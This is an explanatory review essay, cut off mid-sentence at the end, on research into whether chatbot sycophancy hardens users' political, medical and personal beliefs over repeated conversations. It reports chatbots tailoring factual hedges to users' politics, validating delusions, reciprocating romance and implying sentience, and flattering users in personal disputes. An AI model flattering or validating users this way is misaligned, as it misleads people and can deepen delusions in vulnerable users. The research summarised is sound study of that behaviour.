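After each conversation, the researchers asked the chatbot factual questions. Both chatbots stated the same facts with more or less confidence depending on the user's politics. When asked whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 presidential election, ChatGPT gave a plain "no" to about 60 to 70% of the most conservative users and over 85% of centrists and liberals. Most of the others got a more hedged denial, which might mention "concerns" before saying that investigators had found no evidence. ChatGPT's answers about the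 main cause of global warming did not vary with the user's politics, and it told nearly every user that vaccines do not do more harm than good.

Most of the adaptation came early. The researchers measured how similar each chatbot reply was in meaning to the user's message. Average scores were mostly between 0.65 and 0.80, and each extra round raised similarity by only 0.0016. Similarity rose most clearly in conversations with extreme conservatives, where replies and messages started further apart and converged quickly. These results are better evidence that chatbots adjust quickly at first than that they keep moving towards the user. Similarity also doesn't establish agreement, since a reply can repeat a claim in order to rebut it.

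Bisbee and colleagues looked for a similar effect among real people in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They counted politically loaded terms, such as "illegal immigrant" and "undocumented worker", in 7,674 conversations, and scored the user's and the chatbot's wording from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative). When the user's score was one point higher, the chatbot's was 0.32 points higher on average. They excluded conversations in which people explicitly asked for a partisan text.

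The check shows that chatbots pick up partisan wording outside the laboratory. It doesn't confirm the 60 to 90% figure, because a chatbot can use someone's vocabulary and still disagree. The logs also come from two old models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The link between the user's wording and the chatbot's was stronger, at 0.42, when the researchers compared different conversations by the same person. The chatbot therefore seems to have followed the wording of each conversation rather than a fixed impression of the user.

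### Stated opinions and inferred identities

A chatbot can agree with an opinion the user has just expressed, or it can guess what someone like the user would think. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) treats these as separate kinds of sycophancy, since the second requires a stereotype. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) found evidence of the second kind. They gave political questionnaires to six leading models, and the answers shifted when they changed only the questioner's stated identity.

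If a chatbot generalised in this way during ordinary use, Ruth's doubts about vaccines might change what it told her about taxes. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, September 2026) tested this in 7,500 conversations with six systems. Simulated users revealed their views on a topic over several messages, then asked the chatbot for its own. Users who had discussed abortion also asked about gun control. All six systems could place users correctly on a political scale when asked, but only Grok 4.3 changed its answers on gun control to suit them.

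The systems differed widely on abortion itself. Timoneda scored answers from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). GPT-5.5 nearly always took a position, averaging 8.4 with strongly liberal users and 4.8 with strongly conservative ones. The 4.8 average is close to the middle of the scale, which fits a Financial Times test, reported by Hvylya, that found chatbots nudging people towards moderate views. Gemma 4 refused to take a position with anyone. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and hardly ever with others.

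Timoneda also scored the replies before the final question, and some systems did lean further towards the user's side as the user revealed more. For each step in the user's politics on a five-step scale from strongly conservative to strongly liberal, DeepSeek V4 Flash's first reply moved 0.35 points towards the user's side and its fourth moved 1.08. Mistral Small 3.2 shifted by almost the same amounts. Grok 4.3 instead argued against strongly liberal users. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six systems kept the same position with every user, while Grok made some concessions to climate sceptics.

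### Tone, emphasis and fact

Chatbots therefore seem to adapt their tone and emphasis more readily than their factual claims, and these changes would contribute to a feedback loop to different degrees. Using the user's vocabulary, or acknowledging that she is worried, gives her no new evidence, but it could still strengthen her belief if she mistakes sympathy for agreement. Developers can at least partly separate sympathy from agreement. Pulipaka and colleagues' accuracy instruction made several models noticeably colder, but a version that also asked for proportionate warmth cut GPT-6-Astra's failures from 27.4% to 8.2% without making it noticeably colder.

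Changing a factual claim would have the most direct effect, because a user who trusts the chatbot would take the claim as evidence. In these studies, such changes were uncommon on questions with a well-known answer, such as whether people are causing climate change. Hedging about the 2020 election is a milder change. A user who gets a qualified denial when someone else would get a plain "no" has less reason to give up a false belief.

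Changes of emphasis are probably the most likely to sustain a loop, since Chandra and colleagues' simulations suggest that users have trouble noticing when a chatbot is selective about which true facts it presents. Recommended sources matter too, because outside information would protect a user less if the chatbot sent conservatives to conservative outlets and liberals to liberal ones. This part of the loop is untested here, because none of these studies followed real users to see whether they read the sources.

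If Ruth asked ChatGPT directly whether vaccines do more harm than good, it would almost certainly say no. But she might complain that drug companies put profit first, which was one of the populist-right user's arguments about vaccines. A chatbot could largely agree with her on that without saying anything false, and her next question might be about what the companies are hiding. A test that used only the direct question would miss this kind of agreement.

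## Whether repeated conversations change what people believe

A chatbot that favours its user's side might not change the user's beliefs, might shift them once, or might shift them a little further with each conversation. There is a feedback loop only if the shift grows. Detecting this requires measuring the same people's beliefs repeatedly, and no published study appears to have done so for political or factual beliefs over weeks of chatbot use. Most experiments have measured the effect of one short conversation. Longer studies either focus more on relationships than on beliefs or rely on chat records with no comparison group.

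### One short conversation

In Batista and Griffiths' experiment, people guessed the rule behind the sequence 2, 4, 6 and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They guessed and rated again after each of two new sequences from a chatbot. The median participant took 5.4 minutes. The results depended heavily on how the chatbot chose the new sequences.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (points) |
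|---|---|---|
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Ordinary GPT-5.1, with no instructions on choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| At random from sequences that fitted the true rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |

The ordinary chatbot had about the same effect as the one with instructions to confirm people's guesses. But most of the 62-point gap between the ordinary chatbot and the random sequences arose because people who saw random sequences lost confidence. Someone who thinks the rule is "add two each time" knows this is wrong after seeing 4, 20, 6. The ordinary chatbot raised confidence only slightly, and its main fault was seldom showing people anything that would have surprised them.

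More people left before the final rating when they saw random sequences (16.1%) than when the chatbot confirmed their guesses (1.8%), but too few left to account for such a large gap. Contradicting people's guesses made them much less confident, but they did not find the rule significantly more often than people whose guesses were confirmed.

Participants in this experiment had held their beliefs for only a few minutes and had no stake in them. Batista and Griffiths say that political and social beliefs might be harder to shift because people hold them more firmly, or easier because developers train models heavily to avoid giving offence on such subjects.

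Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, tested political beliefs in three experiments with 3,285 people, four topics and four language models. The shifts of roughly 3 points in extremity and 4 in certainty described earlier came from brief conversations. The experiments also separated the effect of presenting one-sided facts from the effect of validating the user. The one-sided facts drove the changes in extremity and certainty, while validation drove people's enjoyment. Removing the validation but keeping the one-sided facts would probably make a chatbot less pleasant without doing much to stop it hardening opinions.

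People in these experiments saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. Naive users in the formal models make a similar mistake.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied what people believe about their own quarrels. In two experiments, 1,605 people imagined being in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either backed them or sided with the Reddit users. In another experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns.

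People who got sycophantic replies felt more in the right than those who got non-sycophantic ones, by 62% and 43% in the imagined disputes and by 25% in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends, by 28%, 21% and 10% respectively. The effects were smallest in the most realistic experiment, but still substantial for a single chat. Making the replies warmer had no significant effect on either outcome, which fits Rathje's finding that content matters more than tone. It also made no difference whether people thought a reply came from a person or an AI system.

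These percentages compare a chatbot that backs the user with one that takes the other side. According to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, the second chatbot was instructed to be critical but polite. Some of the difference may be because criticism made people doubt themselves, not because agreement made them surer.

A comparison with a neutral chatbot would separate these effects. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison, in an experiment with 1,099 people. After a single conversation about a conflict, users of the sycophantic chatbot blamed the other person no more than users of the neutral one did, and were no worse at taking the other person's perspective. This doesn't directly contradict the result from Cheng and colleagues,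 who asked how right people felt, not how much they blamed someone else. But it suggests that the harm from agreement depends a good deal on what the user would otherwise have heard.

### A bias that grew with repetition

Glickman and Sharot observed a bias growing as people kept using an AI system, although the system wasn't a chatbot. First, 50 people each saw 100 groups of 12 faces, each group for half a second, and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half of the groups were more sad than happy, but people answered "more sad" slightly more than half the time. Glickman and Sharot then trained an image-recognition network on these answers.

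Next, 50 new participants judged 300 groups of faces. For each group, they answered, saw the network's answer, and could then change their own. In a parallel version, people replaced the network. They studied the original group's answers and then made their own judgements, which another 50 new participants saw. The table shows the share of "more sad" answers at each stage of both versions, where 50% would mean no bias.

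| Stage | With the AI | With people in its place |
|---|---|---|
| Original participants | 53.1% | 53.1% |
| The network, or the people who replaced it | 65.3% | 54.8% |
| New participants beforehand | 49.9% | 50.6% |
| New participants during the 300 trials, on average | 56.3% | 51.5% |

The percentage for people working with the AI rose from 50.7% in their first block of trials to 61.4% in their last. Both percentages are based on answers they gave before seeing the network's answer to the same faces, so they had learned a habit and weren't just copying. People working with human partners showed no significant change over time.

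The network exaggerated the bias because the original answers were noisy. If someone's answers are 53% "sad" and otherwise random, the best way to predict them is to say "sad" every time, which is right 53% of the time. Glickman and Sharot confirmed this by training the network on random answers with a 3-point tilt, and it labelled every group sad. When they trained it on accurate answers with the same tilt, its tilt stayed at 3 points. A model that learns from people's opinions might therefore exaggerate a slight majority view on a confusing subject but not on a clear one.

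People's trust in AI also contributed. They changed their answer 32.7% of the time when the AI disagreed with them, compared with 11.3% when a human partner did. When Glickman and Sharot told participants that the network was a person, bias rose only to 55.3% by the last block. When they told participants that human answers came from an AI, bias rose to 54.6%, although it had not grown when human answers were correctly labeled.

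This loop differs from the one that sycophancy could produce. The network's answer didn't depend on what the participant had just said. It changed people's minds by giving answers that differed from their own, and it moved everyone in the same direction. The experiment is closer to the slow loop through all users described earlier, but it covers only one cycle, since no network went on to learn from the newcomers' more biased answers.

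Repetition can also improve judgement. In another of their tasks, people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. Working with an accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. In a follow-up, 50 people who used only the accurate algorithm improved by 3.6 points, and the improvement grew from block to block. Another 50 used an algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points. Their own estimates drifted upwards by 5.0 points, and this drift also grew over time.

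Glickman and Sharot found that an accurate algorithm and a biased one influenced people equally, although people thought the accurate one had influenced them more. If chatbots work similarly, one that is usually right about vaccines could gradually correct a user's doubts, and one that is wrong could mislead the user just as much without their noticing.

### How long one conversation's effect lasts

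Whether brief shifts add up depends partly on how much of each one remains when the next conversation starts. Suppose that each chat raises Ruth's certainty by 4 points, about the size of the effect in Rathje's experiments, and that a share r of everything she has gained so far remains by the next chat. After n conversations, her total gain is

4 × (1 − rⁿ) ÷ (1 − r)

| Share of the gain that remains | After 4 conversations | After 12 conversations | Eventual limit |
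|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 points | 4 points | 4 points |
| Half | 7.5 | 8 | 8 |
| 90% | 14 | 29 | 40 |
| All | 16 | 48 | No limit until she is certain |

The same conversation could therefore do almost no harm or quite serious harm, depending on a number that researchers haven't measured for certainty. The calculation also assumes that every chat has the same effect, but the effect might shrink as Ruth hears familiar arguments again, or grow if her questions become more one-sided.

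One experiment followed up with participants a month later, which gives some idea of how quickly effects fade. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans each chose a political issue and described their position on it. They then had up to four exchanges with a chatbot that posed as a member of their own party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with them.

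The conversations had no detectable effect on how strongly people held their positions, even immediately afterwards. An agreeing chatbot from a person's own party, the version most like a sycophantic one, strengthened people's positions no more than the others did. This seems to conflict with Rathje's results, but Kim and colleagues designed their chatbots to test the effect of party labels, not to supply as many one-sided facts as possible.

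The conversations did change how people felt about the parties. The gap in warmth toward the parties was 5.3 points smaller among people who had talked to an agreeable opponent than among those who had talked to an agreeable ally. This difference was no longer significant when 1,627 of the participants answered the questions again at least four weeks later. The only lasting effect on polarisation was that people whose ally had disagreed with them still saw their party as further from their own view.

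The effects of one short conversation can largely vanish within a month. Kim and colleagues didn't measure how much remained after a day or a week, which is what matters for frequent chatbot users, and feelings about a party may fade at a different rate from confidence in a fact. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) includes a longitudinal experiment with 1,104 Democrats, but it doesn't test repeated use because each participant had only one five-minute conversation, with a chatbot either playing a typical Republican or debating whether cats are better than dogs.

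Conlon and Schwardmann's decision experiment gives an indirect hint about longer exposure. Chatbot advice moved people further from their initial leanings if they often used AI outside the experiment. If months of use had made people rely on chatbots for confirmation, frequent users should have moved less. But nobody assigned them to use AI often, and they may be better at getting useful advice from it.

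### Three weeks of personal advice

The longest relevant experiment comes from Ibrahim and colleagues, who describe their work as the first longitudinal experimental evidence on sycophantic AI. They recruited a sample of Americans that matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity, and analysed data from 1,364 of them. They randomly assigned each person to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks, each of at least seven turns. All the chatbots used GPT-4o.

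The conversations were about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Ibrahim and colleagues chose situations in which the user had done or was considering something possibly unwise, so that uncritical support could do harm. If agreement steadily made people surer of themselves, the effect would probably appear in conversations like these.

People's certainty after each conversation stayed flat or fell slightly over the three weeks. Users of the sycophantic chatbot felt surer than users of the challenging one but not significantly surer than users of the neutral one. The sycophantic chatbot also had no significant effect on intellectual humility or on how favourably people compared themselves with the average person.

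This is evidence against a general increase in confidence, but the study could easily have missed people becoming more certain of a particular belief. People picked a topic for each session from a list of 16, so their certainty in the first and last sessions may have been about different topics. The chatbots also didn't remember earlier conversations. Ruth's case would differ if she returned to the same worry each time and her chatbot remembered it.

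Users' feeling that the chatbot understood them did grow slightly with both the sycophantic and the neutral chatbot, and it grew faster with the sycophantic one. By the end, users of the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. The gap between their inclination to ask the chatbot and to ask friends and family was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, than for users of the neutral chatbot. This difference appeared early and then persisted, which looks more like a single shift than a feedback loop that strengthens over time. Users of the sycophantic chatbot were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), though they spent no less time with other people.

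These outcomes concern relationships, but they could affect beliefs indirectly. In the formal models, information from outside the conversation moves a mistaken user back towards the truth, and for personal worries much of that information comes from friends and family. In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues had 592 people discuss a problem with a chatbot once and then think about raising it with someone close to them. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough, by 0.26 standard deviations, and expected to need more effort to make the other person understand. If Ruth felt that way after discussing the flu shot, she might not mention her doubts to her sister or her doctor. The experiment measured expectations but didn't check whether anyone avoided a conversation.

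### People who reported delusional spirals

Chat logs from people whom chatbots may have harmed cover much longer periods. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* draws on 391,562 messages from 19 people, some of whom exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months. The researchers found participants through a survey for people who felt a chatbot had harmed them psychologically, through the Human Line Project, which supports such people, and, in a few cases, through journalists. They left out logs that showed no evidence of delusions.

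Because of this selection, the logs can't show how common such cases are. They also can't show which chatbot behaviours are dangerous, because the researchers had no logs from equally heavy users who came to no harm. The researchers had no information about most participants' earlier mental health, so it is unclear how many would have developed delusions anyway.

The logs are more useful as a record of how a spiral proceeds. The median conversation had 14 messages, but the longer half of conversations contained more than 90% of all messages. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot became much more likely to express it too within the next three messages, and to imply that it was sentient. Conversations also continued for more than twice as long after romantic messages as after others. A feedback loop would produce this pattern, but so would users who were already deeply attached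 to the chatbot, because they would both declare their love and keep talking.

In a clear case of escalation, one participant began by using a chatbot to write fiction and came to believe that the chatbot was a sentient version of one of the characters. A single case can't establish how much the chatbot contributed, but the study described earlier of how users and chatbots influenced each other in 19 such cases suggests that chatbots helped to keep delusions going.

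The researchers found signs of sycophancy in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages. But their definition is broad and includes summarising what the user has just said, which 36.3% of the messages did. People also do this to show they are listening, without necessarily agreeing. A language model labelled the messages, and its labels matched those of the majority of human raters 78% of the time. About 81% of the chats used GPT-4o, so the 70% figure is weak evidence about newer models, although the smaller number of chats with GPT-5 also contained sycophancy and delusions.

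### A week of conversations with Claude

To estimate how often such things happen, researchers need a sample that doesn't depend on who comes forward. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect privacy, the team had language models rate the conversations and summarise groups of similar ones.

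The models classified 0.076% of conversations (about 1 in 1,300) as having a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example because Claude had confirmed a delusion or made something up. They classified 0.048% (about 1 in 2,100) as showing signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief, such as thanking Claude for opening their eyes or acting on a conspiracy theory. Sharma and colleagues consider their estimates of actual harm a lower bound, because many people would never mention in the chat what they came to believe or do.

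The risk also varied with the subject. Sharma and colleagues counted moderate as well as severe cases, and included conversations in which people handed over moral judgements or personal decisions. By this broader measure, about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried some risk, compared with about 5% of those about health and under 1% of those about software. An average across all conversations therefore understates the risk for someone who uses a chatbot to discuss a medical worry.

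When a conversation threatened to distort the user's view of reality, the distortion usually grew as the conversation went on. Typically, the user looked for validation, Claude provided it, and the user built on it. Claude seldom invented facts. It mostly validated what the user already believed or sounded too certain about things nobody could know. This is the closest anyone has come to observing the loop in ordinary use. But selecting the worst conversations exaggerates the growth, because it leaves out conversations that started just as mildly and stayed mild.

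The rate per conversation also can't be converted into a rate per person, because Sharma and colleagues did not follow users from one conversation to the next. Consider someone who has 1,000 conversations in a year. If severe cases were spread evenly across all conversations, the chance of having at least one would be

1 − (1 − 0.00076)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 53%

The data don't show whether severe conversations are spread across many heavy users or concentrated among a few people. If they are spread out, many heavy users occasionally get a bad reply, which may have no lasting effect. If a few people have nearly all of them, those people are almost certain to have one, and the chance for everyone else is close to zero. That small group would then get bad replies repeatedly, which is the condition for a loop.

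Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Moderate and severe cases became more common from late 2024 to late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The rise also appeared within the riskiest subjects, so a change in what people talked about can't fully explain it. But the people who leave ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to disclose personal problems. A rise across all users also doesn't mean that any one user's beliefs were becoming more distorted.

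### Whether people prefer a chatbot that agrees

A feedback loop also depends on people returning to the chatbot, and several experiments suggest that agreement encourages this. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated sycophantic replies as better, trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. Rathje and colleagues found that people consistently chose sycophantic chatbots over disagreeable ones. Neither result shows that people want to be flattered, because the alternative was a chatbot that argued with them or told them they were wrong.

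Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people discuss a personal situation with three unlabeled chatbots in random order. One was sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. These people were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging chatbot tended to value its objectivity.

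In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, by contrast, people did not prefer greater sycophancy. They also weren't more likely to seek a chatbot's advice on the tasks where it pushed people further towards their initial leanings. The results may differ because many of the decisions in that experiment, such as how to invest money, call for information, while people with a personal problem may mostly want someone to understand it. Ruth could want both for her medical worry, so it is hard to predict which chatbot she would choose.

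Ratings from Claude's users suggest that preference can also depend on whether people notice the harm. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users had actually adopted a distorted belief. But when users had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message that Claude had drafted, the share was well below average. Sharma and colleagues point out that these users had often expressed regret, whereas people who had adopted a false belief mostly went on believing it.

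## The case that chatbots pull people towards mainstream views

Most people who ask a chatbot about vaccines or elections probably get a fairly conventional answer. Several writers argue that these answers matter more than the rare conversations that end in delusion. They expect chatbots to move public opinion back towards expert views and so repair some of the damage these writers blame on social media.

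### Why a chatbot might favour expert opinion

The philosopher Dan Williams made this argument in a March 2026 essay, *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*. He thinks social media shifted influence from experts and editors to the public, and so gave more weight to popular prejudices and conspiracy theories. He thinks chatbots shift influence back to experts and editors, and he calls them "a technocratising force", as Roper reports in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (2026).

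Part of his case is about incentives. People who post on social media quickly get likes and reposts and learn to post what their followers like, while ranking for engagement favours alarming and divisive posts. An AI company, by contrast, wants to sell something close to expert knowledge. Partisan or false answers would make the product worse and could bring lawsuits and bad publicity.

The rest of the case concerns how chatbots present expert opinion. If Ruth mentioned the nurse's video, a chatbot could explain how doctors tell a reaction to a vaccine from a coincidence, and it wouldn't get impatient at her tenth question. Doctors and officials often come across as condescending when educating people. Chatbots deliver the same opinions "without such status threats", as Williams puts it in a passage quoted in From Arse to Elbow's *Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026), a critical blog post.

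Williams builds on Matthews's *Pro-social media*, which distinguishes media that lead people to different views of reality from media that lead them to a shared one. The printing press was the first kind, and American television news was the second when there were only three networks. A feed shows each person a different selection, whereas a chatbot behaves much the same for everyone until the user gives it context, and Matthews thinks most people give it very little. His example is Elon Musk's Grok. When people on X asked it about the video of an immigration agent fatally shooting a driver, it answered that she had not been trying to run him over, even though many of the conservatives in the discussion didn't want that answer.

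Williams accepts that sycophancy and personalisation cause real biases, but he argues that a chatbot only has to be more reliable than whatever people would otherwise use, and he thinks it usually is. This argument is stronger for some users than for others. Even a rather flattering chatbot is probably an improvement for Ruth if she would otherwise have spent the evening watching videos about vaccine injuries, but probably not if she would have phoned her doctor. Williams also compares sources at a single moment, whereas feedback loops develop over time. A chatbot could start out more accurate than a feed and become less so for a particular user.

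Matthews calls sycophancy his main reason for doubt. He is inclined to think it produces delusions only in a minority of users, after they have given the chatbot a great deal of context. He may be right about delusions, but milder agreement seems to need much less context, since a one-paragraph profile increased it in tests by Meta's researchers.

Williams calls his thesis "highly speculative" and says it comes mainly from his own use of chatbots, according to Hvylya. He expects an effect only "at the margin", and thinks that bringing immigration policy closer to what voters want would do much more to reduce right-wing populism. He also concedes that experts are often wrong and that chatbots could reduce the variety of views in circulation. Matthews warns that the consensus on network television news left out things people needed to hear. In 1961, the head of CBS fired a journalist, Howard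 K. Smith, for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging segregation in the South.

There may also be no single mainstream for chatbots to represent. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes political quizzes that researchers gave to seven chatbots, two of them openly political, and notes that openly political chatbots are starting to divide the market. William Brady and Eli Finkel argue that advertising will change the incentives anyway (*Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*).

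### A test with simulated voters

John Burn-Murdoch, a data journalist, tried to measure the effect in the Financial Times on 28 March 2026. His data came from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of Americans, according to Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026). According to James Rosen-Birch, an organisational scientist who criticised the article in UnHerd (2026), Burn-Murdoch had language models play the part of users, gave half of them political views taken from survey data, and had them all discuss politics with leading chatbots.

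Every chatbot nudged people away from the most extreme positions, but not all in the same direction. Grok moved conversations towards the centre-right, which pushed most people to the right and only hardline conservatives towards the centre. GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek moved conversations towards the centre-left by similar amounts, which pushed most people slightly to the left and moderated those on the far left.

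So people moved towards the position of the chatbot they were using, which brought them closer to the centre only if they had started further from it than the chatbot. If conservatives mostly chose Grok and liberals mostly chose ChatGPT, the two groups would end up with different views.

Burn-Murdoch also found that chatbots almost never agreed that elections were rigged or that vaccines cause autism. Both beliefs are more common among people who post on social media than in the general population. This part of his analysis is the most convincing, and it fits the audit of simulated partisans, in which ChatGPT told nearly all of them that vaccines do not do more harm than good.

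The political scale is more doubtful. A post on From Arse to Elbow, written after an exchange with Burn-Murdoch, concludes that the survey questions emphasised differences between the parties, and that the far-left end of the scale was roughly where Barack Obama stood. If so, some of the people whom the chatbots "moderated" held ordinary Democratic views. The same post points out that moderate opinion and expert opinion can differ. News programmes that gave climate sceptics equal time for the sake of balance moved towards the middle of the debate and away from the science. Expert opinion on flu shots is also far from the midpoint between "safe" and "dangerous".

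### How far the simulated voters moved

A simulated user's reply isn't evidence of how a person would react, so Burn-Murdoch needed some rule for turning a conversation into a change of opinion. By Rosen-Birch's account, he took a weighted average:

new position = 0.8 × old position + 0.2 × chatbot's position

Take a user at 9 on a ten-point scale. The table shows where the rule puts them after different replies.

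| Chatbot's position | User's new position |
|---|---|
| 6 | 8.4 |
| 8 | 8.8 |
| 9 | 9.0 |
| 10 | 9.2 |

A reply at 8 panders to this user by most standards, yet the rule still counts the result as moderation, as it would for any reply even slightly milder than the user's view. If Rosen-Birch has described the method correctly, the distance people moved is an assumption, and the informative finding is that the chatbots' replies were milder than the views of the most extreme users.

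Burn-Murdoch reportedly took the 20% from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025), which measured how far chatbots could shift 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Rosen-Birch correctly objects that the study neither used such a rule nor found a uniform shift of 20%. Still, the figure is not absurd. People who initially disagreed with the chatbot moved 15.2 points towards its position on a 100-point scale. Under the 20% rule, someone who starts at 25 and hears a case for 100 would move 15 points. But these chatbots had instructions to persuade, and one that simply answers a question would probably move people less.

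Modelling belief change as a weighted average also rules out hardening, where a mild reply makes someone surer of their view. Suppose Ruth is 70% sure that flu shots are dangerous, and the chatbot mentions one alarming fact that would justify 60% confidence in someone with no prior opinion. An average that gives the reply a fifth of the weight lowers her confidence to 68%. Under Bayes' rule, the fact multiplies her odds by 1.5 and raises her confidence to 78%. Averaging treats the reply as an opinion to compromise with, while Bayes' rule treats it as new evidence. People may do either, but hardening can't be detected in a study that assumes they average.

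### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Experiments with real people support Williams more strongly. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. A chatbot then argued against the theory over three rounds, answering those reasons. Belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the effect was just as large two months later. Many psychologists had assumed that people who hold conspiracy theories believe what they want to and that facts would hardly affect them.

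The same researchers have since tried to find out why it works. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,193 American adults that changed one feature of the conversation at a time. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, starting at about 81 on average.

| Version of the conversation | Model | Average fall in belief (points) |
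|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argues against the theory with facts | GPT-4 | 10.9 |
| Chatbot has instructions to inform, not persuade | GPT-4 | 11.6 |
| Chatbot keeps its replies short | GPT-4 | 13.8 |
| Researchers present the conversation as a debate | GPT-4 | 11.9 |
| Participants know the chatbot will try to persuade them | GPT-4 | 9.1 |
| Chatbot has instructions to persuade without evidence or reasoning | GPT-4 | 3.8 |
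| Chatbot argues against the theory with facts | GPT-5.2 | 14.6 |
| Chatbot sends one message and the conversation ends | GPT-5.2 | 11.8 |
| Chatbot discusses something unrelated | GPT-5.2 | 1.4 |

In the GPT-4 experiment, removing facts was the only change that clearly weakened the effect, although the experiment could have missed differences of less than about 6 points. Without facts, the chatbot told more stories and appealed more to empathy, but its effect was about a third as large.

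This seems to support Williams's point about chatbots' information better than the point about their politeness. Chatbots have so much information available that they can answer almost anyone's particular reasons for a belief, and Costello and colleagues suggest that a person with the same evidence might do as well. Presenting the conversation as a debate made no detectable difference, but the researchers changed only what participants expected, not how polite the chatbot was. In pooled data from three experiments, the effect was about 2 points larger for each step on a seven-point scale of trust in AI, but people with fairly low trust still moved by 10.7 points. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, found that the method also works when people think the chatbot is human.

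Most participants still believed their theory afterwards, but less firmly. In the standard GPT-4 version, the average belief rating fell from 80.5 to 69.6, and 16.5% of those who had leaned towards belief ended up leaning towards disbelief. With GPT-5.2 that share was 23.1%, compared with 1.5% of people who had discussed something unrelated. In the GPT-4 experiment, the average fell less, by 8.0 points, among people who said the theory was very important to their view of the world. These effects are limited, but good for a short conversation about a belief that many thought immovable.

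### Chatbots with instructions to argue

One objection is that the researchers had instructed these chatbots to argue against the user's belief, whereas the chatbot Ruth uses at home has no such instruction and may simply agree with her.

The version in which the chatbot was told to inform partly answers this objection, because belief fell just as far when the chatbot wasn't trying to persuade anyone. But its instructions still asked for relevant facts and counterarguments. The result shows that facts against a belief can weaken it without an attempt to persuade, but it doesn't show how often an ordinary chatbot would bring those facts up.

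The same problem affects other persuasion studies. Stafford's *Language models are persuasive* discusses an experiment by Lin and colleagues on the 2024 US presidential race, in which chatbots shifted voters' attitudes slightly, mostly by being civil and giving evidence. These chatbots sound like the one Williams describes, but Lin and colleagues had prompted them to make a respectful, evidence-based case.

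Conlon and Schwardmann's decision experiment is closer to ordinary use, because their standard chatbot wasn't told to oppose anyone. It still brought people with opposite leanings closer together. This may be the best evidence available for Williams's argument, though most of the decisions were about things like investments and gifts, where people have less at stake than in politics. In the number-guessing experiment, by contrast, an ordinary chatbot made people surer of wrong answers.

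The persuasion research also shows that chatbots can move people in any direction. Hackenburg and colleagues assigned each chatbot a position from a politically balanced list, and a conversation of about nine minutes shifted people towards that position by 9.4 points on average. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) found that chatbots could persuade people of conspiracy theories, but that a further conversation reversed the new beliefs. Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate information also greatly reduced its ability to create such beliefs. True claims therefore seem to have some advantage, provided that the developer requires the chatbot to be accurate.

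A chatbot that offers more facts can be less reliable than one that offers fewer. Hackenburg and colleagues found that telling chatbots to use facts and evidence made them 27% more persuasive than simply telling them to persuade. But for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under those instructions, compared with 78% under other instructions. The inaccurate claims did not seem to make it more persuasive. They came with the larger number of claims, and a user would have had trouble distinguishing them from the accurate ones.

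Telling the chatbot about the user's attitudes or background so it could tailor its argument added surprisingly little, less than half a point on average. This is mildly reassuring about deliberate manipulation, but it doesn't bear on sycophancy, where the concern is which side the chatbot takes rather than how well it argues.

How long the effects last also matters for anyone hoping that chatbots will steadily moderate the public. In Hackenburg's study, 36 to 42% of the shift from a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. Under the earlier formula for repeated conversations, if 40% of the gain survives from one month to the next, monthly conversations could add up to at most

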